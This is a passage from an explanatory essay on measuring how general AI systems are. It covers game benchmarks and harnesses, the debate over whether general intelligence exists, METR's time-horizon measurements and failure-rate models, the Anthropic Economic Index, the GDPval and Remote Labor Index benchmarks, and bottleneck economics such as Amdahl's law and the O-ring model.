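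A more useful test, as with the shopkeeping agents, is whether the harness supplies someone else's thinking about the task. Chollet similarly distinguishes "system-centric" generalisation, the ability to handle situations new to the system, from "developer-aware" generalisation, which also requires that the developer hasn't prepared for them. A harness with hints about particular games fails the second standard. Keeping the model's own reasoning meets it, because the method is the same for a game, a contract or a bug report. The human testers also remembered their thoughts from one move to the next. The 99.9% is therefore a fair measure of the system that customers use, and the 62.7% measures how well the model performs when it has to manage its own memory through notes.

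*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that a harness may also provide tools, organise the planning and decide how often to call the model, none of which the benchmark specifies. In another test, Astra could write and run code, and it built its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. These programs are good evidence of vertical generality because no person supplied them. But the human testers had no computer to write code on, so the comparison with them is less fair.

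Harness makers have since reported similar results with other models. Strands Agents says that Claude Opus 5 completed every level and scored 99.95% with its open-source harness. That figure is self-reported, and the foundation warns against reading such scores as evidence of progress towards AGI. To show how easy the public set is to game, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on it by replaying human moves.

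Astra's efficiency was perhaps more surprising than its score. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. But the scoring counts actions in the game and leaves out thinking. That run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 each, whereas the foundation paid people roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses.

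The action count also leaves out everything a model learned in training, which an evaluator should take into account under Chollet's definition. Developers can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the ones it solves, which improves its skill at learning this kind of game. The foundation believes that something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with its two earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct code numbers for colours on those puzzles without being told them. Private games that differ from the public ones make such preparation less useful, but they can't show how much occurred. Astra's result is strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games of this type from little play, but weaker evidence that it would learn an unfamiliar trade as quickly.

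### Is any intelligence general?

Some researchers doubt that even people have general intelligence. Turing Award winner Yann LeCun said "there is no such thing as general intelligence" in *EP20* (December 2025) of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, as quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people are highly specialised and only think they are general. For example, he said they are bad at chess because they can't remember enough positions to search through the possible moves.

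Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat, but argued that brains are general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, because a system with their design could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he thought it remarkable that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

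LeCun and three co-authors answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, people with finite memory, time and attention "handle only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

No person, animal or machine could do well on every possible task. Consider a rule that gives a yes or no for every possible set of answers to a questionnaire with 60 yes-or-no questions. Most such rules have no pattern that would allow a shorter description, so writing one down takes 2⁶⁰ bits, or about 144 petabytes. No current AI model could store that much, and almost certainly no brain could. If the task list contained every possible rule, people, animals and machines would all score practically zero. A related result, the No Free Lunch theorem, is that all optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over every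 possible problem.

Hassabis's standard has the opposite fault. Like Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, it sets no limit on time or memory. Without such a limit, most of the differences people want to measure between systems disappear.

The useful lists lie between these extremes, and human performance varies a good deal among them. Chollet gives the example of finding a route through a set of points. When there are few points, people are nearly optimal at finding the shortest route. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point. Both tasks are easy to state, but only finding short routes resembles something our ancestors needed to do. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is general in a limited sense, like physical fitness, which lets a person run, swim and climb mountains but not survive on Venus.

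The two sides also disagree about whether tools count. LeCun judges a chess player alone at the board, while Hassabis gives people credit for what they have built. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, supports Hassabis's view by comparing people with animals. A falcon would drown in the deep sea and a sperm whale can't fly, but people have built machines that fly faster than the falcon and dive deeper than the whale. Without machines, people would lose to both animals. The page also treats generality as a matter of degree and recommends judging it by how much a system learns rather than how much it knows.

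There is less disagreement on that last point than the argument suggests. LeCun and his co-authors propose replacing AGI with a goal based on how quickly a system can learn new tasks and how wide a range it can learn. In a later post reported by The Decoder, LeCun described intelligence as the ability to solve new problems without prior training, which is close to Chollet's view. He and Hassabis also assessed the AI of the time similarly. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both thought large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis considered current systems "nowhere near" it.

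## How long a task can be: time horizons

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) proposed a sliding scale to replace the single threshold that people assume when they argue about whether a system counts as AGI. He defined a t-AGI as a system that outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task.

"Most cognitive tasks" is a horizontal requirement, since a system that beat experts only at law would fail at every t. The time t is a proxy for vertical generality, because an expert can finish much larger pieces of work in a month than in a minute. Ngo doesn't say how much help the system may have, but a system that relied on an expert for most of the month would hardly have beaten experts.

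| Time t | Some of what a t-AGI would have to do better than experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answer trivia questions, recognise objects, judge whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text, look up facts, justify an opinion |
| 1 hour | Sit exams, diagnose patients, give legal opinions, learn the rules of a new game |
| 1 day | Negotiate business deals, develop new apps, review scientific papers |
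| 1 month | Found a startup, supervise large projects, make new scientific discoveries |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

In 2023 Ngo thought that existing systems were 1-second AGIs and close to being 1-minute AGIs. He also extended the scale to groups, so that a (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together for time t. He typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

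Ngo says the ladder ends at a year because longer projects can almost always be split into subtasks that don't require the full context. One commenter objected that learning higher mathematics from scratch or becoming a surgeon takes longer than a year. This is a good counterexample, since someone who missed the first two years of medical school couldn't take over for the third. Also, if a person splits the project into subtasks, the system has had outside help.

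Another commenter argued that equally long tasks can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. The commenter had helped design a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and spent a month or two building concepts that applied only to that device. Summarising a 10,000-page book might also take a person a month, but the commenter expected language models to manage it soon. The commenter thought the lidar work would require algorithmic breakthroughs.

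Ngo replied that he expected AI to become able to do one-month tasks closer together in time than one would otherwise expect, but not all at once. He also thought that AI would take much longer to match the summary an expert could write in a month, because that summary would explore many connected concepts in the book. That is probably true, but it defends the book example by making the task more like the lidar one. The kind of work a task involves still seems to matter at least as much as how long it takes.

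### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a METR paper, turns a similar idea into a measurement, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI completes with 50% probability, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Finding a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times. The AI agents attempted each task about eight times without human help, and each attempt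 counted as a success or a failure.

METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve passes 80% at the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original results that Ord later analysed, had almost exactly this ratio, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

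The time horizon is closer to vertical generality than most of the measures discussed so far. The agent has to finish the task alone, and unlike tailcalled's fraction of subtasks, the horizon accounts for the size of the task. But it leaves out the horizontal half of Ngo's definition, because nearly all the tasks come from a few technical fields.

The horizon isn't the length of time an agent can run, either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A task also has to be a coherent unit that can't be trivially split. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an evaluator can't lengthen a horizon by combining small tasks.

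The length of a task depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave some real problems in METR's code to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. On another task, the maintainers needed less than five minutes to write simple comments in ten files, but the agents failed in all 30 runs.

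The maintainers' advantage was what they already knew about the code. Explaining it all to an agent would have been outside help. An eight-hour horizon therefore refers to what a capable newcomer could do in eight hours, which an experienced employee might finish in a few hours.

### The trend and its limits

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of about two seconds. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since then. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger suite of 228 tasks, including these:

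| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |

On the new suite, the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. In the comments under his 2023 post, Ngo had guessed, haphazardly by his own account, that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, or double every five and a half months. Growth on METR's tasks has been somewhat faster, though his guess covered most cognitive tasks, not just software.

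The estimated trend changed when METR changed its task suite. On the old suite, the estimated doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. On the new one, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for the earliest GPT-4 fell by 35%. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

The newest models are the hardest to measure because they are near the limit of what the task suite can measure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. If METR leaves out the tasks it has published, the estimate falls to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because Opus 4.6 did so well on a few machine-learning research problems among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems. The model may just be good at them, but an estimate that drops by nearly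 five hours when a few tasks are removed isn't precise.

Only 31 tasks in the suite take eight hours or more. METR has timed people on five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. No task takes longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its record in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. It had added no later model by August.

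Critics have raised similar problems with shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the best models advanced during 2025. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that the sample of human testers is small and biased.

These criticisms weaken the estimate of any one model's horizon more than they weaken the trend. If all the testers took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be twice its correct length, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would distort the trend as well. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the lead researchers, acknowledges that if METR has misjudged the length of its longest tasks, it could also have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

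### Why long tasks fail

Suppose a task consists of equal steps that must all go right, and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. Its chance of completing n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 50% after 69 steps. For an agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the chance falls to 50% after 693 steps. The two agents' success rates on a single step differ by less than one percentage point, but the second agent can do tasks ten times as long with the same 50% chance of success.

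An agent can also complete longer tasks by repairing its mistakes. If the first agent notices and fixes nine of every ten errors, only one step in a thousand leaves an unfixed error, so it too reaches 693 steps. Kwa and colleagues found signs of such progress when they read through failed attempts. Repeating an action that didn't work accounted for 12 of 31 failures by an older version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early or submitting an answer without checking it.

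The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that this is roughly what METR's data show. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive element:

probability of success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

If an agent fails at a constant rate as it works, doubling the length of a task squares its probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Under this model, how an evaluator divides the work doesn't matter, so one 60-minute task is as hard as six 10-minute tasks that all have to succeed.

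The model has one free parameter and METR's curve has two, so the model makes a testable prediction that the 80% horizon should always be ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, reasonably close to METR's estimate of 15.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original suite. Ord's model therefore predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the measured value was 27 minutes.

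One explanation is that agents fail more often early in a task than later on. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things last, which lets the failure rate change over time:

probability of success = 0.5^((t ÷ h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so for the same 50% horizon the agent does worse on short tasks and better on very long ones. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model and for people. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that this probably refuted his own hypothesis. He put the typical k at about 0.6 for AI agents, against 0.37 for people. With a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, the formula gives:

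| Failure rate | k | Predicted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 93 minutes |
| Falls as it does for a typical AI agent | 0.6 | 44 minutes |
| Falls as it does for people | 0.37 | 14 minutes |

A k of about 0.48 would produce the measured 27 minutes, so Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to that of humans. But Hamilton's estimate for it was similar to those for other agents. Ord said he was puzzled, and suggested that the data for any single model might be too noisy to settle the question.

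A falling failure rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. Ord noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, and its chance of getting through each hour without failing is 90% on half of the tasks and 10% on the rest. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks overall. Ord's original model would put its 80% horizon at 19 minutes, but the true figure is about 12, because the agent often fails hard tasks even when they are short. At two hours it succeeds 41% of the time instead of the predicted 25%, because nearly all of its successes are now on easy tasks.

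METR's tasks do seem to vary this much. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. By its analysis, a model that was probably Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of around 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty, but only about 5 minutes for a task picked at random. METR's own estimate on the new suite was 42 minutes. A METR researcher who commented on the analysis thought METR's method should give a result closer to the figure for a random task, and a statistician who works with METR had got higher figures from a similar statistical model. Neither disputed that equally long tasks differ in difficulty.

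The way METR draws its curve may also have widened the gap. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake that had made all the curves slightly too shallow. The mistake had raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered most 80% horizons. Some of the effect remains, because strong agents occasionally fail at very easy tasks and the curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower everywhere. When METR counted every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

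Errors in the estimated task lengths also lower the 80% horizon. METR thinks 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so some tasks that look short are really long, and failures on them are counted as failures on short tasks. Of the curves METR compared, the one that best predicted results on unseen tasks gave every model the same slope, and therefore the same ratio between its two horizons. This is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from the ratio for Opus 4.5 alone.

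The explanations have different implications for someone delegating work. If agents really fail early, the owner of a long job could check on it after the first hour and then monitor it less closely. If some tasks are much harder than others, that check would help less than learning which tasks not to delegate.

At higher standards of reliability, the estimated horizon depends heavily on which curve is fitted to the data. For a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a k of 0.6 gives 15 seconds. METR's type of curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but Ord reports that it gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. METR thinks measuring 99% horizons directly would take around 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

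### Horizons in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to nine benchmarks. The best models at the time had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics and software. Their horizons on visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because they perceived the screen poorly. METR also mentions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes when making coffee in the real world.

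These differences explain how an AI could complete an hour-long programming task and still fail at a computer task that takes a person two minutes. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* noted that the best systems then scored a little over 40% on the original OSWorld, where tasks take people a median of about 112 seconds. It also noted that AI could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. Agents now do far better at computer tasks like those in OSWorld, so the gap METR found has probably narrowed considerably. But a test made mostly of two-minute tasks can't show how long their time horizon now is.

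A time horizon also means little where task length doesn't predict success. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs, and METR's researcher says they don't know why the usual link between length and success disappears here.

A single time horizon for all cognitive work would therefore depend mostly on the mix of tasks measured. A separate horizon for each domain would be more informative, as with the bookkeeping and event-planning systems.

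### Longer, or more varied?

Longer tasks may be harder because they give an agent more chances to make a mistake, or because they contain more kinds of work. Hamilton warns that time and difficulty are so strongly correlated in METR's data that they are practically the same variable.

The shape of the curve can't distinguish the two explanations, because an agent that makes no random errors but completely lacks certain skills can produce exactly Ord's half-life curve. If each hour of work has a 10% chance of requiring one of the missing skills, the agent's success rate on tasks of t hours is 0.9^t, which falls to 50% at about 6.6 hours.

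Repeated attempts at the same task are more revealing, because a missing skill causes a failure every time, while random slips cause only occasional failures. METR, which then put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, looked at the model's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all the failures had been random slips at a constant rate, with six attempts at each task, fewer than 7% of the tasks would have given the same result every time, but about two-thirds did.

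Near its horizon, then, GPT-5's failures depended more on which tasks it faced than on chance. Missing skills are a natural explanation, though some of the tasks it always failed may have been longer than METR thought. Kwa and colleagues also found that among tasks of the same length, models did worse on "messier" ones, such as novel tasks or those in a changing environment.

A short step that requires a weak skill can lower an agent's success rate more than a long stretch of work it does well. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 100 minutes in programming and one minute in visual computer use, and that Ord's model holds for both. It completes an hour of programming 66% of the time. Adding another minute of programming lowers that to 65.5%, but adding a minute of clicking through a web form instead lowers it to 33%. An employer would see an agent that fails at 61-minute tasks, although its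 main weakness is using web forms.

A task's length still matters on its own, as in the vending machine simulation, where every subtask was simple. METR's suite captures little of this effect because it leaves out long strings of independent, repetitive work, and its environments mostly don't change unless the agent changes them.

An experiment could vary a task's length and variety separately. To vary length, an agent could keep one shop's accounts for a month and then for a year, with each month's figures depending on the last. To vary variety, it could do a month of accounts that also includes a dispute with a supplier and a visit to the tax office's website, with the whole task taking the same number of human hours as the plain month. If the agent did badly on the year of plain bookkeeping, it would need a better memory or more careful checking. If it failed at the varied month instead,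 it would need new skills, which would probably make it useful for other jobs too.

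## Whole jobs: how many are reached and how much of each is done

O\*NET, the US government's jobs database, lists the tasks for around 800 occupations, including bookkeeping. The list for physical therapists covers patient education and research as well as hands-on treatment. Economists use these lists to work out which parts of a job a machine might take over, since machines often replace people in particular tasks but not in the whole occupation.

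The database fits tailcalled's scheme if each occupation counts as a task and the items listed under it count as subtasks. The number of occupations in which an AI does some of the items then measures its horizontal generality, and the share of items it does within one occupation measures its vertical generality in that job. The lists include physical work, which tailcalled leaves out, so a language model could answer every question about injured knees correctly and still score low on physical therapy.

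### The Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index uses O\*NET to track what people do with Claude. For the first edition, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, used a Claude model to match a million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans to O\*NET tasks. O\*NET has too many task statements to compare with every conversation, so the team arranged them in a tree, and the model worked down from broad groups to a single task. A request to find out why a program keeps crashing might be matched to "modifying software to correct errors".

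A task counted as having AI use if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. The results were:

| Share of the job's tasks with AI use | Share of occupations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At least 25% | 36% | Physical therapists: research and patient education, but not hands-on treatment |
| At least 50% | 11% | Marketing managers: market research and strategy, but not coordinating trade shows |
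| At least 75% | 4% | Foreign language and literature teachers: planning courses, but not keeping student records |

Claude therefore had a part in many jobs but covered most of the tasks in very few.

In the fourth edition, published in January, Anthropic (2026) reported that 49% of jobs had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks. That figure had barely changed by the fifth edition, published in March (Anthropic, 2026). For the share of jobs with AI use in at least three quarters of their tasks, the January report still cites the first edition's figure of 4%.

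The 36% and the later 49% are not directly comparable. The 36% comes from one sample, while the 49% combines all the editions and counts every task that reached 15 conversations in at least one of them. The combined figure can therefore never fall, and it would probably rise a little even if people's habits stayed the same, because each new sample gives rare tasks another chance to reach 15 conversations.

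More surprisingly, the figure hardly moved between November 2025 and February 2026, even though Anthropic released two stronger models during that time. Perhaps people had already tried Claude on most of the tasks a chatbot can help with. The newer models may still have done more of each task, but the Index wouldn't show it, because it counts a task in full whether Claude did all of it or only suggested a better opening sentence.

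### Use is not ability

People may not use an AI for everything it can do. In a separate report on the labour market, Anthropic gives the example of authorising drug refills for pharmacies. A language model could speed this up, but Anthropic had never observed Claude doing it. The law may require a pharmacist's or doctor's approval, the records may be in software that Claude can't open, or people may not have thought to ask.

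Usage counts can also overstate ability. Someone who asks Claude what to eat for high cholesterol adds to the count for dietitians, though no dietitian took part and the advice may have been poor. Handa and colleagues couldn't see what users did with the answers. They classified 57% of usage as augmentation, in which the person learns or works on the result with Claude, and 43% as automation, in which Claude does the task with little human involvement.

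Anthropic's labour market report compares actual AI use with an estimate of what is theoretically possible. The estimate, from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, gives a task a score of 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Computer and mathematical jobs score 94%, while their actual coverage was 33%.

The 94% measures how much of a programmer's job AI could contribute to, not how much it could do alone, since a task that takes half as long with a language model still takes a person the other half. The 33% is defined more strictly, because it counts only work-related use and gives half credit when a person and Claude do the task together. The gap would therefore be large even if everyone used AI as much as they could, so it does not show that employers are using only a third of AI's ability.

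For the sixth edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) asked about 9,700 Claude users what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. They generally gave higher figures than the usage data for their occupations suggested, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. The phrase "entirely on its own" usefully excludes work where AI only helps. But the sample was far from typical, with about 30% of respondents in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. People with at least 15 years' experience gave figures about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year. Experienced workers may do work that is harder to automate, or be better at noticing what the AI leaves out.

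### Weighting a job by time and success

In January, Anthropic introduced a measure called effective AI coverage, which weights each task by the time it takes:

effective coverage = sum over the job's tasks of (share of working time × Claude's success rate)

People had used Claude for only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but one of these, reading documents and entering the data, takes up most of their day. As an invented example, if the two tasks took 70% of the workers' time and Claude succeeded in 80% of attempts, effective coverage would be 56%, even though only 22% of the tasks had any AI use. By contrast, people had used Claude for half of microbiologists' tasks, but not for the laboratory work that takes most of their time.

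This is the weighted coverage from the calculator example, with success rates in place of the share of subtasks done. It is a better estimate of vertical generality than a count of items, but it depends on Claude's judgment of whether a conversation succeeded. The success rates are also probably too high, because users, like OpenAI's researchers, choose which tasks to hand over.

Success also depends on how much help the AI gets from people. When companies sent Claude automated requests through its programming interface, its success rate fell to 50% for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. For ordinary chats, Anthropic extrapolated that the rate would fall to 50% at about 19 hours. Part of the difference is outside help, because chat users can break the work into steps and correct mistakes as they go. Part may also come from the kinds of tasks people bring to each service.

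### Paying for finished work

A more direct way to measure ability is to give an AI the kind of work people are paid to do and have someone judge the result. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, does this for 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task requires a deliverable, such as a report, spreadsheet or presentation. Experts in the field compare the AI's version with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

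In the first results, the experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in a little under half of the comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that the best models were approaching experts in the quality of their deliverables, and that scores had been rising at a roughly steady rate.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported a very different result in the same month. It tested AI agents on 240 complete projects that freelancers had already done for pay, including animated videos, architectural plans, video games and data analysis. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects.

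Both tests compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, so their standards were similar, but their tasks differed much more. GDPval's tasks tend to involve documents and other office files, which language models handle well, while many of the freelance projects depend on drawing, sound, animation or three-dimensional design. For example, an AI could write a good report on a building but be unable to draw a usable floor plan for it.

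The unit of work also differs. Each GDPval task is one well-specified deliverable, for which an expert has already decided what the client needs and gathered the background. Scores rose when the models got more context, which suggests that this preparation matters a good deal. A freelance project may require several connected pieces, and a client who ordered an animation with a matching soundtrack won't accept the animation alone. Suppose a project has five pieces, each with a 48% chance of being good enough. If the chances are independent and all five must pass, the client will accept the project 2.5% of the time. The result matches the published figure only by coincidence, and real failures aren't independent, but the calculation shows that a model could do very well on deliverables and very badly on projects.

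GDPval is the better test of horizontal generality because it covers a range of occupations, while the Remote Labor Index is closer to a test of vertical generality. Both results are for models from autumn 2025, which are much weaker than the best models now, so they are more useful for comparing the two tests than for judging what AI can do today.

AI work that passes half the time can still save money if checking it is quick. Suppose a report takes a professional six hours to write and an AI's draft takes one hour to check. If half of the drafts are good enough and the professional rewrites the rest from scratch, the average report takes four hours. The professional gets through 1.5 times as much work, but the AI is still far from doing the whole job.

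### Why partial coverage can add so little

If AI takes over a share *a* of the time a job requires and does that part *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − a + a ÷ s)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. Even if the AI's part takes no time, the remaining work takes as long as before, so automating 90% of the working time makes the job at most ten times as fast. The limit is lower if someone has to check the AI's work. The last column assumes that checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work used to.

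| Share of working time automated | Maximum speed-up | Maximum speed-up with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 4.8 times |
| 100% | Unlimited | 5 times |

If no one checks the AI's work, raising the automated share of a job from 90% to 99% makes the job ten times faster, as did going from nothing to 90%. The last part of a job can therefore matter as much as all the rest, which the fraction of subtasks automated doesn't reflect. If a person has to check the results, the last 10% matters much less, because checking is the main limit on speed. An AI reliable enough to need no checking would then be a bigger improvement than one that could do a few more tasks.

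These limits concern time. The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993 concerns quality. He named it after the small rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its simplest form, the value of a product depends on the quality of every step multiplied together:

value = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q lies between 0 and 1. If nine steps are perfect and the tenth has a quality of 0.3, the product has 30% of its full value. One weak step lowers the value of all the others, as it did for the research agents that did the engineering well but still had their papers rejected.

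In the model, the remaining human work can also become more valuable. Suppose all ten steps start with a quality of 0.8, so the product is worth about 0.11. Raising the last step to 1 adds less than 0.03. If AI first makes the other nine perfect, the same improvement in the last step adds 0.2, over seven times as much. Anthropic's January report cites an argument by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb that partial automation can raise workers' incomes for this reason, at least until AI can do the whole job.

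How much bottlenecks matter to the wider economy depends on how easily one task can replace another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, the tasks depend on each other, so the slow ones hold back the whole job. If it is above 1, workers can concentrate on whatever AI speeds up most. Anthropic estimated that Claude's use at the time implied an extra 1.8 percentage points of US labour productivity growth a year for a decade if the elasticity was 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, the estimate fell to between 0.7 and 0.9 points, and with 1.5 it rose to between 2.2 and 2.6. Allowing for Claude's failures lowered the 1.8-point estimate to 1.2 points for chat use and 1.0 for companies' automated requests. The estimates rest on many assumptions, but they show that how easily tasks replace each other can matter as much as how often the AI succeeds.

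### More code than software

Programming is a good place to look for bottlenecks because developers leave records of every stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when AI tools were less common.

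The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The combined effects were much larger at the start of the process than at the end.

| Stage | Activity compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
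| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the later stages, where people still had to review the changes and decide when the software was ready.

The headline comparison slightly exaggerates the drop. According to Eastwood's MIT Sloan School of Management article *AI boosts worker productivity*, the team didn't calculate an effect on releases for the agents that work alone, because these can't release software directly. The 30% therefore covers only the first two generations, which raised releases by about 10% and 20%. Those two generations raised commits by about 140%, which is the fairer figure to compare with 30%.

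A count of releases may also miss some of the benefit, because a team that used to publish ten improvements in each monthly release might now publish twenty. Data from four app marketplaces partly address this. The number of new apps grew, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not. Either many of the new apps were poor, or customers had no time to find and try them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, so it could have missed benefits there.

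Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. A simplified version of their model shows how restrictive this is. Let C be the amount of code and R the human effort spent on review and release, both starting at 1 and with equal weight:

output = (0.5 × C⁻³ + 0.5 × R⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If C doubles and R stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even if C becomes unlimited, output rises by only 26%, so producing more code hardly helps once it is plentiful.

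### Rebuilding the job

These calculations assume that people's part of the work stays the same, but an employer can change it. Demirer told Eastwood that the disappointing results reflect ways of working designed before AI. He suggests making teams smaller and moving resources to the stages that delay the rest, such as merging changes, releasing products and maintaining them.

In the simplified model, output can depend heavily on how developers use the time AI frees. Suppose they used to spend half their time writing code and half on review and release. If AI makes code unlimited and they spend all their time on the later stages, R doubles. Output then rises to about 2.5 times its original level, compared with 1.26 times if they had the same AI but used the freed time for something else.

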